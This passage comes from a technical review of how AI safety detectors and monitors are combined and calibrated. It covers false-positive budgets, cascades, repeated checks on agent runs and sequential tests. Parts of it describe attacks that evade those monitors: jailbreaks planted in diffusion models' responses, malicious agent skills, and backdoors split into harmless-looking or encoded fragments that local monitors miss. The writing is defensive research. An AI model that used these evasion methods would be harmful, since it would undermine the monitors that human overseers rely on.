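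*EMBER* (Sasli, Seebaluck and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting plasma waves in the solar wind, uses the same 100 background recordings for all three stages, leaving no untouched data to measure the false-alarm rate. Sasli and colleagues rank each detector's scores against those recordings, search for the weights that catch the most wave events while flagging at most one of the 100 recordings, and report the result as a 1% false-alarm rate. The search favours weights that happen to suit these recordings, so the rate on new ones is probably higher.

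They then add 15 more detectors, each with its threshold just above its highest score on the same 100 background recordings. This raises recall from 26 to 39 of the 42 labelled events, apparently without any extra false alarms. But a new background recording has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring above all 100 on any given detector. If the 15 detectors erred independently, together they would flag about 14% of new background recordings. Their errors surely overlap, so the true figure is lower. Sasli and colleagues call the 1% approximate because they had so few background recordings. In the template, the operator would merge all the scores first, then set a single threshold on fresh data.

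### Four rules on the same three signals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly compared a learned combiner with fixed ones in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with an entirely blank response and fills in the blanks over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers measured three signals during this process. The first is the ratio of refusal words to compliance words in the model's predictions before it fills in any blanks. The second is how fast the predictions then drift from their starting point, and the third is how fast the balance moves from refusal to compliance.

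Four rules combined the signals, each with a target FPR of 10%. The any-alarm rule gave each signal a third of the false-positive budget. The second rule scaled the signals and set one threshold on the largest, and the third scaled them and set one threshold on their sum. The fourth was a logistic regression with out-of-fold predictions. The table gives recall for the three settings where the any-alarm rule did worst and for one where it did well. PAD and DIJA are attacks that plant text among the blanks of the response, and LLaDA and Dream are families of diffusion models.

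| Model and attack | Any-alarm | Largest score | Sum | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Measured FPR | 8.7–9.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The any-alarm rule left about a tenth of the false-positive budget unused. Joint calibration of the largest score recovered that part, which added between 0 and 2.5 points of recall. In Bach and colleagues' own table, the logistic regression gained between 20 and 32 points over the any-alarm rule in the first three settings at almost the same FPR, so most of the lost recall came from how the rule merged the signals. This contradicts their claim that the union bound largely explains why recall is so much lower than expected from the signals' good rankings.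 On LLaDA-1.5, the any-alarm rule caught DIJA attacks about as often as random alarms would have.

One likely reason is that some attacks lower a signal that others raise. On LLaDA-8B, a random DIJA attack has a higher refusal ratio than a random benign prompt only 17% of the time, so an unusually low ratio is evidence of an attack. The any-alarm rule flags only high ratios, but a logistic regression can learn a negative weight. For plainly worded harmful requests, the figure is 94%, so no single weight suits both kinds of attack. If Bach and colleagues fitted a separate model for each attack, as the layout of their results suggests, an operator who needs one combiner for all attacks should expect a smaller gain.

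The learned combiner also did worse than the any-alarm rule in two cases. On Dream-7B, where one signal detects PAD almost perfectly, its recall was 13 points lower. On plainly worded requests to LLaDA-8B, with a 5% budget, its recall was 69.0%, compared with 75.3% for the any-alarm rule. By the lemma, the true likelihood ratio can't do worse than any other rule at the same FPR, so the regression approximated it poorly in these cases. Summing the scores did worse than taking the largest in three of the four settings, because two uninformative signals diluted the useful one.

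The FPRs in this comparison are weak evidence about future traffic. Three different rules have a measured FPR of exactly 10.0% on the 450 benign prompts, which suggests that Bach and colleagues counted false alarms on the same predictions they had used to set the thresholds. In a related table, the any-alarm rule has a "guaranteed" limit of 5% but a measured FPR of 5.1%. The excess probably comes from rounding. Splitting the 5% equally among three signals gives each 7.5 false alarms out of 450 prompts, and rounding up to eight allows up to 24 in total, or 5.3%.

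Recall can collapse even after proper recalibration, as a test in Chinese shows. Bach and colleagues kept the English lists of refusal and compliance words but reset the thresholds on benign Chinese prompts. Recall on plainly worded harmful requests to LLaDA-8B fell from 78% to 6%. The model still refused most of these requests, but in Chinese words that were not on the lists, so the signal missed the refusals and no new threshold could have fixed it. With lists derived from Chinese prompts, the refusal ratio separated harmful from benign requests at least as well as it had in English.

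### A gate with nothing to filter

Designers sometimes write the merging rule by hand to express how the detectors should check one another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentTriad*, did this for malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. They compute three scores from the model's internal states as it reads the task and the skill. Boundary (B) uses the state at the very end of the prompt, Operation (O) uses the states for the skill's instructions and code, and Geometry (G) measures departures from the usual relationship between a harmless skill's stated purpose, its operations and its context. The combined score is

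$$S = \max\{B,\ \min(O, G)\},$$

with an alarm at 0.5 or above. Boundary can therefore raise an alarm alone, but Operation needs Geometry to confirm.

Yu and colleagues tested simpler rules with the same fitted scores. The figures are averages over seven models, with five sources of skills weighted equally.

| Rule | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 92.58% | 9.51% |
| O alone | 80.04% | 0% |
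| G alone | 92.42% | 0% |
| max(B, O) | 97.05% | 9.51% |
| max(B, min(O, G)) | 96.73% | 9.51% |

Requiring confirmation from Geometry lowered recall by 0.32 points and removed no false alarms. It couldn't have removed any, because the gate applies to Operation and every false alarm on these data came from Boundary. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not the best one on these measures and that an operator should use independent data to choose among the options.

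Geometry alone had almost the same recall as Boundary and no observed false alarms. All the rules use a threshold of 0.5, which is unrelated to any false-positive budget. If an operator were willing to accept an FPR of 9.51%, Geometry's threshold could be much lower, and Geometry might then beat the full rule. A combiner fitted to the three scores would probably have given Geometry the most weight, since it also ranked malicious skills above harmless ones most reliably.

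The FPR depends heavily on how the sources are weighted. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full rule flagged 33 of 2,915 harmless skills, or 1.1%. Giving each source equal weight raises this to 8.5%, because the rule flagged 5 of the 22 harmless skills from one small source and 10 of the 63 from another.

### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

Gate AI is a commercial detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks that combines three classifiers. The only results reported here are the vendor's own. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, treat the detector as a black box, so the combining rule is not public. They pool 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, get out-of-fold scores by five-fold cross-validation, and apply a single threshold to every benchmark. This is better than tuning a threshold for each benchmark, because in deployment we don't know which benchmark a request resembles.

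Goehausen and Sousa describe the choice of threshold in two ways. In one description, they choose the threshold with the highest F1 (a measure that balances precision and recall) among those with an FPR of at most 1% on the out-of-fold scores. In the other, they find the threshold with the highest F1 on each fold, with no limit on false positives, and take the median. The five thresholds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. They call this tight clustering, but the values span almost half the range from 0 to 1. The F1 scores hardly differed, at 98.5% to 98.7%, probably because few prompts score in the middle of the range. F1 is therefore little help in choosing the threshold, and the choice has to depend on the false-positive limit.

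Only the first method sets a limit on the FPR, but it chooses the threshold and measures the FPR on the same scores. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, which follows from the F1 reported for a detector that flags everything. That leaves about 3,260 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allows about 33 false positives. With so few, counting noise alone makes the true rate uncertain by about a third in either direction, even for traffic that looks just like the benchmarks. The out-of-fold scores also come from five different models, while customers use a sixth, so the exact ranking argument doesn't apply. Scoring an unused set of benign prompts with the finished detector would solve both problems.

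### Attacks the combiner has never seen

A fitted combiner learns from past attacks, so the main worry is that it will fail on new ones. Canale tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of logs and 26 types of attack. The simulation was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The budget was ten false positives a day, out of about 415,000 logged events.

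The merging rule made an enormous difference even with the same signals. Adding them up found 2% of attacks within the budget. Noisy-OR, which treats each signal's weight w as an independent probability of an attack and computes the chance that at least one is right, found 10%. A version that strongly discounts common signals found 49%. It sets

$$w = \frac{\text{score}}{1+f/10},$$

where f is the number of times a day that the rule behind the signal fires. A rule that fires once a day keeps about 91% of its score, and one that fires 200 times a day keeps about 5%. Since nearly all events are benign, f is a rough measure of how common the signal is in benign traffic. The discount therefore does the job of the denominator in the likelihood ratio, and it needs no examples of attacks.

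A learned combiner, trained on simulated periods with labelled attacks, added another 14 points. Canale reports that it also generalised to new attack types better than the rules it combines. This is encouraging, but the rules are a low standard because they generalise poorly. In a separate test, rules tuned on 16 attack types had a recall of 85% on those types and 22% on the ten that Canale wrote later. The recall of a fixed fusion of the tuned signals fell from 97% to 30%. The learned combiner could therefore beat the rules on new attacks and still do much worse on them than on familiar ones. The simulation also favours combining in general, because every system's logs are complete and easy to link.

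Fixed rules can perform worse when someone adds a poor detector. Canale's recall within the budget fell from 52% to 33% when the frequency-discounted rule included signals from a neural network that looks for unlikely connections between accounts and machines. A fitted combiner can give such a detector a weight near zero.

Canale also fixed thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others. The better fusion rules averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false positives a day, but each exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven periods. That is about what one would expect when thresholds are set right at the limit. Events within a period also aren't independent, because they share employees and machines.

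An operator can check for the same weakness before relying on fitted weights. They leave one family of attacks out of the fit, calibrate the fitted combiner and an equal-weight one to the same FPR, and compare their recall on the omitted family. They then repeat this for every family. If the fitted weights give higher recall only on families they were trained on, equal weights are the safer choice.

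## Detectors in sequence and repeated checks

The combining rules so far require every detector to score every input, and they are applied once per input. Running a guard model on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so operators often use a lighter detector to select which inputs to send to it. They also check the same conversation or agent run many times as it unfolds. In both cases, the overall FPR can be far from what one would expect from the detectors' individual rates.

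### Two detectors in a row

In a cascade, a later detector sees only what an earlier one passes on. Suppose the chat service's probe scores every request and escalates the most suspicious ones to the guard model, and only the guard model can raise an alarm. A benign request then causes a false alarm only if the probe escalates it and the guard model flags it, so

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{cascade}} = \Pr(\text{escalated} \mid \text{benign}) \times \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{benign, escalated}).$$

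The second factor should be the guard model's FPR on the benign requests that the probe escalates. A common mistake is to use its FPR on ordinary traffic instead. If the probe escalates 5.5% of benign requests and the guard model flags 1% of ordinary benign requests, this gives a combined FPR of 0.055%. That figure would be correct if the guard model's false alarms were independent of what the probe escalates, but the same alarming words often trigger both, so the actual rate is probably higher.

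In a million benign requests, the probe escalates 55,000, and the guard model would flag 10,000 if it ran on the full million. The cascade's FPR depends on how many of those 10,000 the probe escalates.

| Guard model's false alarms that the probe escalates | Share of escalated benign requests flagged | FPR of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 550 (no relationship) | 1% | 0.055% |
| 5,000 | 9.1% | 0.5% |
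| 10,000 | 18.2% | 1% |

In the last row, the probe saves compute but removes no false alarms, and the FPR is 18 times what the operator expected. This is the worst case for the FPR, because the cascade flags only requests that the guard model would have flagged on its own. An operator who sets the guard model's threshold on all benign traffic therefore stays within the budget, but may leave part of it unused.

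Topic filters make a large overlap especially likely. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems in which a fast classifier selects content about a high-risk area such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines that content. The benign requests that reach the second classifier are mostly biology questions, which are the ones it is most likely to flag by mistake.

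### Calibrating the cascade as a whole

The remedy is to calibrate the guard model on the benign requests that the probe escalates. If the false-positive budget is 0.05% of all benign requests and the probe escalates 5.5% of them, the guard model may flag 0.05/5.5, or about 0.9%, of the escalated ones.

The escalation rate is an estimate, so giving the whole cascade a single score is safer. A request that the probe escalates gets the guard model's score, and every other request gets minus infinity, as in the backdoor detector by Kou and colleagues. The split-conformal rule and the umbrella algorithm then apply unchanged. With 10,000 benign calibration requests and a 0.05% false-positive budget, the split-conformal rule leaves four calibration scores above the threshold, and the umbrella algorithm with δ = 5% leaves one.

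The guard model runs on only about 550 of those 10,000 requests, so calibration takes little compute. The cascade doesn't reduce the number of benign requests the operator must collect, though. The minimum for a 0.05% budget with 95% confidence is still 5,990, of which about 330 reach the guard model. The operator also has to fix the probe's threshold beforehand. If somebody later loosens it so that the probe escalates 10% of traffic, more benign requests reach the guard model and the bound no longer holds.

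Recall also multiplies across the stages. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the guard model flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks, and no improvement to the guard model can raise that above 95%. The probe's threshold should therefore be loose, so that few attacks are missed at the first stage.

### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades that classify exchanges (a user's input together with the model's response). In the earlier one, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier about three times its size. They set the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming. Because it ran on every exchange, the small model accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute.

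The later cascade replaces it with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe costs almost nothing because Claude computes those activations anyway. It scores the response as Claude writes it, and when the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

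where each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. The probe therefore influences the verdict as well as the escalation. In the offline experiments behind this design, the researchers chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on the test set. That flatters the result, but probably not by much, because equal weights were nearly as good.

The table compares these cascades with two earlier designs. Compute is relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

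| System | Relative compute | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Earlier cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe cascade uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier cascade. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and roughly 0.9% of escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

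The earlier cascade shows that the simple product can be misleading. Its final classifier was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and 10% of 0.1% is 0.01%. The cascade refused 0.036% of production queries, more than three times that rate. Part of the gap may come from real attacks and from differences between WildChat and production traffic. But the single exchange classifier, also set to 0.1% on WildChat, refused 0.038%, so the screening stage seems to have prevented very few refusals. This comparison is rough because the two systems used different classifiers.

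All these refusal rates are measurements, and none comes with a bound. For the probe cascade, a month of production traffic probably makes the sampling error tiny, so the main uncertainty is whether later traffic resembles that of December 2025.

The evidence is weaker for robustness than for cost. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the probe cascade in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time.

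### Fifty checks in one run

The probe scores every token, and one high score is enough to escalate the exchange, so each token adds a chance of a false positive. Cunningham and colleagues reduce these false positives by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens, which keeps a single odd token from triggering an escalation. The same problem arises when a detector checks every message in a conversation or every action an agent takes.

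The any-alarm formulas apply here too, with the n checks of a run in place of the detectors. If each check has an FPR of p, the run-level FPR lies between p and np, and it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if the checks err independently. Fifty independent checks at 0.1% each flag about 4.9% of benign runs. For independent checks at 5% each, Gao gives a run-level FPR of 22.6% after five checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty.

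More data on single checks can't narrow this range, because the run-level rate depends on how the false alarms are spread across runs. Suppose 20,000 benign runs of fifty checks each produce 1,000 false alarms. If each false alarm falls in a different run, 5% of runs are interrupted. If all 1,000 come from 20 runs about explosives in mining, where every check gives a false alarm, only 0.1% of runs are interrupted.

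Long runs suffer most. With independent checks at 0.1%, the monitor interrupts about 1% of ten-step runs but 18% of 200-step runs.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a run. Gao argues that the unit should be whatever takes up a reviewer's time, and one user's task may contain several requests and retries. Larger units leave fewer independent calibration examples. A test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web agents, had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, but a 10% false-positive budget with 95% confidence needs 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and Gao didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

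### Attacks that look harmless at every step

Repeated checks add false positives and may increase recall only slightly. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) studies distributed backdoors, in which an attacker splits a harmful program into K fragments and has a different AI agent produce each one. A later agent assembles the fragments and runs the program.

Their analysis uses total variation distance, written TV, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For any detector that sees one fragment, recall minus FPR is therefore at most the TV between benign and attack fragments. If check i has an FPR of αᵢ and a distance of TVᵢ, its chance of flagging an attack fragment is at most αᵢ + TVᵢ. By the union bound, a monitor that raises an alarm when any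 check does satisfies

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{run}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i, \qquad \text{recall}_{\text{run}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{TV}_i.$$

With three fragments, an FPR of 1% per check and a TV of 2% per fragment, recall is at most 9%. Loosening the thresholds raises this limit only by adding false alarms. With K independent checks at an FPR of about 1/K each, the run-level FPR is near 63% when K is large.

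The recall bound is useful mainly when runs are short or fragments are almost indistinguishable. With fifty steps, an FPR of 0.1% per check and a TV of 2% per step, the bound is 105%, so it does not constrain recall.

A monitor that scores the steps jointly is not subject to the bound, because steps that look normal individually can be abnormal in combination. Suppose two agents each output a string of ten random bits. The two strings are independent in benign runs and identical in attacks. Each string alone has the same distribution in both cases, so the TV is zero and no local check can do better than guessing. A monitor that compares the strings catches every attack with an FPR of 1 in 1,024.

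Hu and Wang found a similar effect on AgentDojo. Once they made the fragments look harmless, a trained prompt-injection detector did no better than chance on single fragments or on all of them pasted together. A monitor perfectly separated attacks from benign runs by testing whether the fragments could be ordered into one object.

A monitor that sees the whole run can still miss an attack it can't decode. In another test, with a 5% false-positive limit, a monitor that read all the fragments but couldn't decode them blocked none of 50 attacks, while one that knew the family of encodings blocked all 50. Hu and Wang treat the second result as an upper bound, because a real operator wouldn't know the encoding.

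### Calibrating the highest score of a run

The operator can calibrate the highest score over the steps of a run, just as with the largest score across detectors. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for monitors that predict whether an AI agent will fail its task:

1. Take n calibration runs in which the agent succeeded.
2. Compute the monitor's score after every step and keep the highest score of each run.
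3. Sort the n highest scores and choose the rank with the umbrella algorithm's binomial formula.
4. In use, raise an alarm as soon as any step's score exceeds the score at that rank.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the threshold flags at most a share α of successful runs, counting a flag at any point in a run, however long the run lasts. This holds however the scores within a run depend on one another, but the runs themselves must be independent. The minimum for a 1% budget is now 299 runs rather than 299 messages. Sadhuka and colleagues note that, for a bound that holds on average, the operator can choose any α and δ that add up to the budget.

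The calibration runs must be complete. If an older monitor stopped some benign runs early, their recorded maximum scores may be too low, which would make the new threshold too low as well.

A single threshold is still more likely to falsely flag long runs than short ones. It bounds the FPR over the whole mix of run lengths, so an operator has to recalibrate if its agents start taking on longer tasks.

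### Tests that hold at any stopping time

The alternative is to accumulate evidence in a way that allows unlimited checks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as α-valid if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long it runs.

Such monitors usually rely on an e-process, a running version of the e-value. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the run is not benign. If the run is benign, her expected wealth never exceeds $1, no matter when she stops. Her chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%, because if it were higher, she could stop on reaching $100 and her expected wealth would exceed $1. An alarm at $100 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. In general, an alarm at 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

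The bet that grows fastest on harmful runs is the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far:

$$M_t = \frac{f_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{f_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the steps in benign runs and 20% in harmful ones, independently. Each flag multiplies M by 20, and each step without a flag multiplies it by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81. Starting from 1, two flags in a row bring M to 400, which is enough to raise an alarm under a 1% false-positive bound. After 29 steps without a flag, M has fallen to 0.002. If the agent turns harmful at that point, it takes four flags in a row to raise an alarm.

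A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this weakness. It adds each score minus a tolerance to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so good behaviour early in a run can't offset bad behaviour later. However, a CUSUM with a fixed threshold will usually raise a false alarm eventually if a benign run lasts long enough. The operator can still calibrate the threshold using the highest total reached in each of a set of benign runs of realistic length.

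Ignoring the effect of repeated checks can make the false-positive rate very high. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods on streams of evaluation scores for language models. A test that repeatedly checked whether the recent average had moved raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one data set and 67% from another, while an e-process did so on 3%.

The e-process guarantee requires the true benign distribution, which is unknown. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step to estimate the likelihood ratio, but estimation errors can invalidate the bound from Ville's inequality. They also offer a version that calibrates a threshold using the highest value of the estimated ratio in each successful run. In that version, the ratio is used only as a score, and the bound comes from the calibration.

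### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two single thresholds on the detector's raw score, one with an average bound and the other with a high-confidence bound. The task was to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems while Claude Haiku 4.5 and a weaker model, Mistral-7B, were writing them. A separate model scored each step. Delay is the share of the solution already written when a correct alarm comes.

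| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, average bound | within the limit | higher than with the high-confidence bound | about half |
| Single threshold, high-confidence bound | within the limit | similar to the calibrated ratio | about half |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold 1/α | above the limit for Mistral at 5% and 10% | highest at strict limits | much later |
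| Likelihood ratio, calibrated on runs | within the limit | similar to the high-confidence threshold | much later |

The uncalibrated ratio's high recall at strict limits comes at least partly from the extra false alarms, which is a good reason not to use 1/α with estimated ratios.

On harmful content, all four monitors stayed within their limits. The calibrated ratio had the highest recall on multi-turn conversations with red-teamers, and the single thresholds had the highest recall on FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges. The single thresholds again raised alarms earlier.

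The delay figures somewhat favour the single thresholds, because each monitor's average includes only the unsafe outputs it caught. A monitor that catches additional difficult cases late has a longer average delay than one that misses them.

By contrast, Sadhuka and colleagues report that, in their own tests on six data sets and three agents, their method had higher recall and controlled false alarms better than thresholds on the raw score. The two groups used different tasks and detectors, so both results may be right. For a safety monitor, I would give early alarms more weight than a few points of recall, so I would try the single threshold first.

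The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. With Mistral and a limit near 30%, recall was above 90% when the monitors used the separate scoring model, but only about 50% when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes no extra work to obtain.

Operators can also calibrate for missed detections. Schirmer and colleagues use unsafe outputs to set a threshold that bounds the share the monitor misses, and accept the resulting false-alarm rate. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves bounds on both error rates for a learned rule that decides when to interrupt an agent. A bound on misses depends on the assumption that future failures resemble past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to cause failures that don't.

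### Combining over detectors and over time

An operator running several detectors over many steps must choose whether to combine across detectors or across steps first. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a separate CUSUM for the meaning of an agent's output, for its uncertainty and for its actions, and raises an alarm based on the largest of the three. Accumulating each signal separately keeps noise in the other signals from hiding a small, steady change in uncertainty.

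The order also matters in Persist-3, a detector of new jailbreak methods by Qian and colleagues. For each known attack method, it averages the evidence −log p over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest of these averages and raises an alarm if that value stays above a threshold τ for three consecutive prompts. Because the averaging comes first, the value is low only if a single known method fits the window as a whole.

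Suppose five prompts come from method A and the next five from method B, and each prompt has evidence of 1 against its own method and 5 against the other. The average over all ten prompts is 3 against each method, so the smallest average is 3. With τ = 2, Persist-3 could therefore raise an alarm on a switch between two familiar attacks. In the experiments, this happened in only 0.6% of streams with a switch. Taking the smallest value for each prompt first and then averaging would give 1, which is below τ.

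For a stream from one known method, Qian and colleagues bound the probability of an alarm at any given moment by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{22\,(\tau-\mu)^2}{b^2}\right),$$

where μ is the average evidence against the true method, b is log(n + 1) for n calibration prompts, and τ is above μ. With 1,000 calibration prompts, μ near 1 and τ = 3, the bound is 16%. If the p-values behaved like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a ten-prompt average would exceed 3 less than once in 100,000 windows, so the bound is extremely loose. It also doesn't cover a whole stream. Qian and colleagues caution that it guarantees no preset alarm rate, because they choose τ on validation data.

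In tests, Persist-3 did better than the bound, raising no alarms on 1,835 streams of 1,000 prompts from a single known attack method. It detected 45.8% of switches to a new method. A competing detector that combines the methods at each prompt and accumulates evidence over the whole stream also raised no false alarms and detected 64.8%. Most of its advantage came from its longer memory, since limiting that memory to ten prompts cut detection to 37.7%. Persist-3's advantage is that an old attack method stops affecting its results after 12 prompts.

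A false alarm here means an alarm on a familiar attack, not on benign traffic. Persist-3 might well raise an alarm on benign traffic, since it doesn't come from any known attack method. An operator would have to either run Persist-3 only on suspected attacks or add benign traffic as another known source.

### Ten tests and two healthy runs

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, examines a monitor that has many tests but too few calibration runs. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm when further training damages a language model. It tracks five statistics of the model's internal representations, most of which measure how many directions the representations spread over. Damage can raise or lower these statistics, so the monitor runs ten CUSUM tests, one for an increase and one for a decrease in each statistic.

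Wang aimed for at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole run, which by the union bound allows each test 0.5%. But Wang had only two healthy runs for setting the thresholds, so a test's observed false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Wang set the thresholds so that neither run raised an alarm, then tested the monitor on a third healthy run. Each of the three runs took a turn as the test run, and the monitor raised a false alarm every time, after 60, 460 and 450 of the 600 steps. In a simulation with 12 independent signals and two calibration runs, the same approach raised false alarms on 98.5% of new healthy runs.

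The monitor detected every kind of damage within 60 steps, but in eight of nine cases, simply tracking the model's prediction error on unseen text detected it at least as early.

Certifying a 0.5% false-positive rate for a single test with 95% confidence takes at least 598 healthy runs. Calibrating the largest standardised CUSUM value across all ten tests and all steps would take 59 runs for the same overall 5% target, plus a few more to set the scales. Each 600-step run took about ten minutes on one graphics card, so the 59 runs and the shared early training would have fitted into about a day.

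## Measuring what a combination adds at the same false-positive rate

An operator can keep almost any combination of detectors within a false-positive budget, but still has to check whether the extra detectors are worth running. Under the any-alarm rule, counting how many more attacks the stack catches after adding a detector is a test biased in the new detector's favour. If the new detector keeps the threshold it used alone, the stack's FPR rises along with its recall, and the original detector would also have caught more attacks at a higher FPR.

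To test fairly what a combination adds, the operator sets the combination and its best single detector to the same false-positive rate on the same benign inputs, then compares their recall on the same harmful inputs.

### Seven detectors, alone and together

Karne made this comparison for the seven detectors mentioned earlier, again setting thresholds on 10,000 benign prompts. The detectors protect Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Four are guard models (Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard), and two are probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's internal state is closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones.

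A request counted as answered if Gemma complied in at least one of eight attempts. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when worded directly and 340 when worded indirectly. Flagging a request that Gemma would refuse anyway prevents no harm, so Karne counted misses on the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

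Used alone at an FPR of 1%, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests, WildGuard missed 177 and Qwen3Guard missed 245. The other four detectors each missed between 259 and 321. The table shows the results of combining the detectors.

| Detectors and rule | FPR | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard, old thresholds | 1.8% | 108 |
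| gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard, tighter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, ranks averaged | 1% | 133 |
| Any of the seven, tighter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

Adding WildGuard at its old threshold cut the misses from 153 to 108 but also raised the FPR to 1.8%. At that FPR, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116. Of the 45 extra catches, 37 therefore came from the higher FPR and only eight from the second detector.

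At a shared false-positive budget of 1%, none of the 21 any-alarm pairs did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. With averaged ranks, only the pair of gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard did better. Using all seven detectors was worse than using the best one.

Sharing the false-positive budget greatly reduces each detector's recall, because these detectors miss many more requests as their thresholds tighten. When the FPR dropped from 1% to 0.5%, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 221 and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 162 to 238. Each detector in a pair has to catch enough of the requests the other misses to make up for this loss. With seven detectors, the shares are even smaller, and some go to detectors that catch very little, such as Llama Guard 3, which caught only 14 of the 344 requests at 0.5%.

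The figure for gpt-oss-safeguard at a 1% false-positive rate is 162 in this series but 153 in the main results. The detector's scores lie so close to 1 that numerical noise changes some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests get a different verdict from one run to the next. The 153 comes from a majority vote over three runs, so even this "single" detector result combines several verdicts. The 95% interval for the best any-alarm pair, 145 to 180, includes both figures, so I would call the comparison a tie rather than say the pair did worse.

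The test also makes combining look worse than it has to, because Karne tightened both members of a pair to the same percentile of their benign scores. An operator could instead give the better detector a larger share of the allowed false positives. Giving it all of them would reproduce its result alone, so the best split can't do worse than the better detector on the data used to choose the split.

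The test also compares every pair with the best of all seven detectors, but an operator who can't afford to run gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 120 billion parameters, needs to know whether a pair beats its own better member. When ranks were averaged, seven of the 21 pairs did. For example, Qwen3Guard with the linear probe missed 225 requests, while Qwen3Guard alone missed 245. Under the any-alarm rule, only one pair beat its better member.

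In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two detectors missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne traced this to the detectors treating blunt language as a sign of harm, so that they tend to miss the same indirect requests. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, the share of answered indirect requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

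Fixing this weakness in one detector helped far more than pairing detectors did. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings and reset its threshold to give a 1% FPR. Its miss rate on 88 held-out requests fell from 78% to 6%, but its FPR on harmless prompts containing words such as "kill" rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

### How much correlated misses cost

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that two detectors miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses, scoring a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of two such variables is the probability that both detectors miss, minus p₁p₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

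$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

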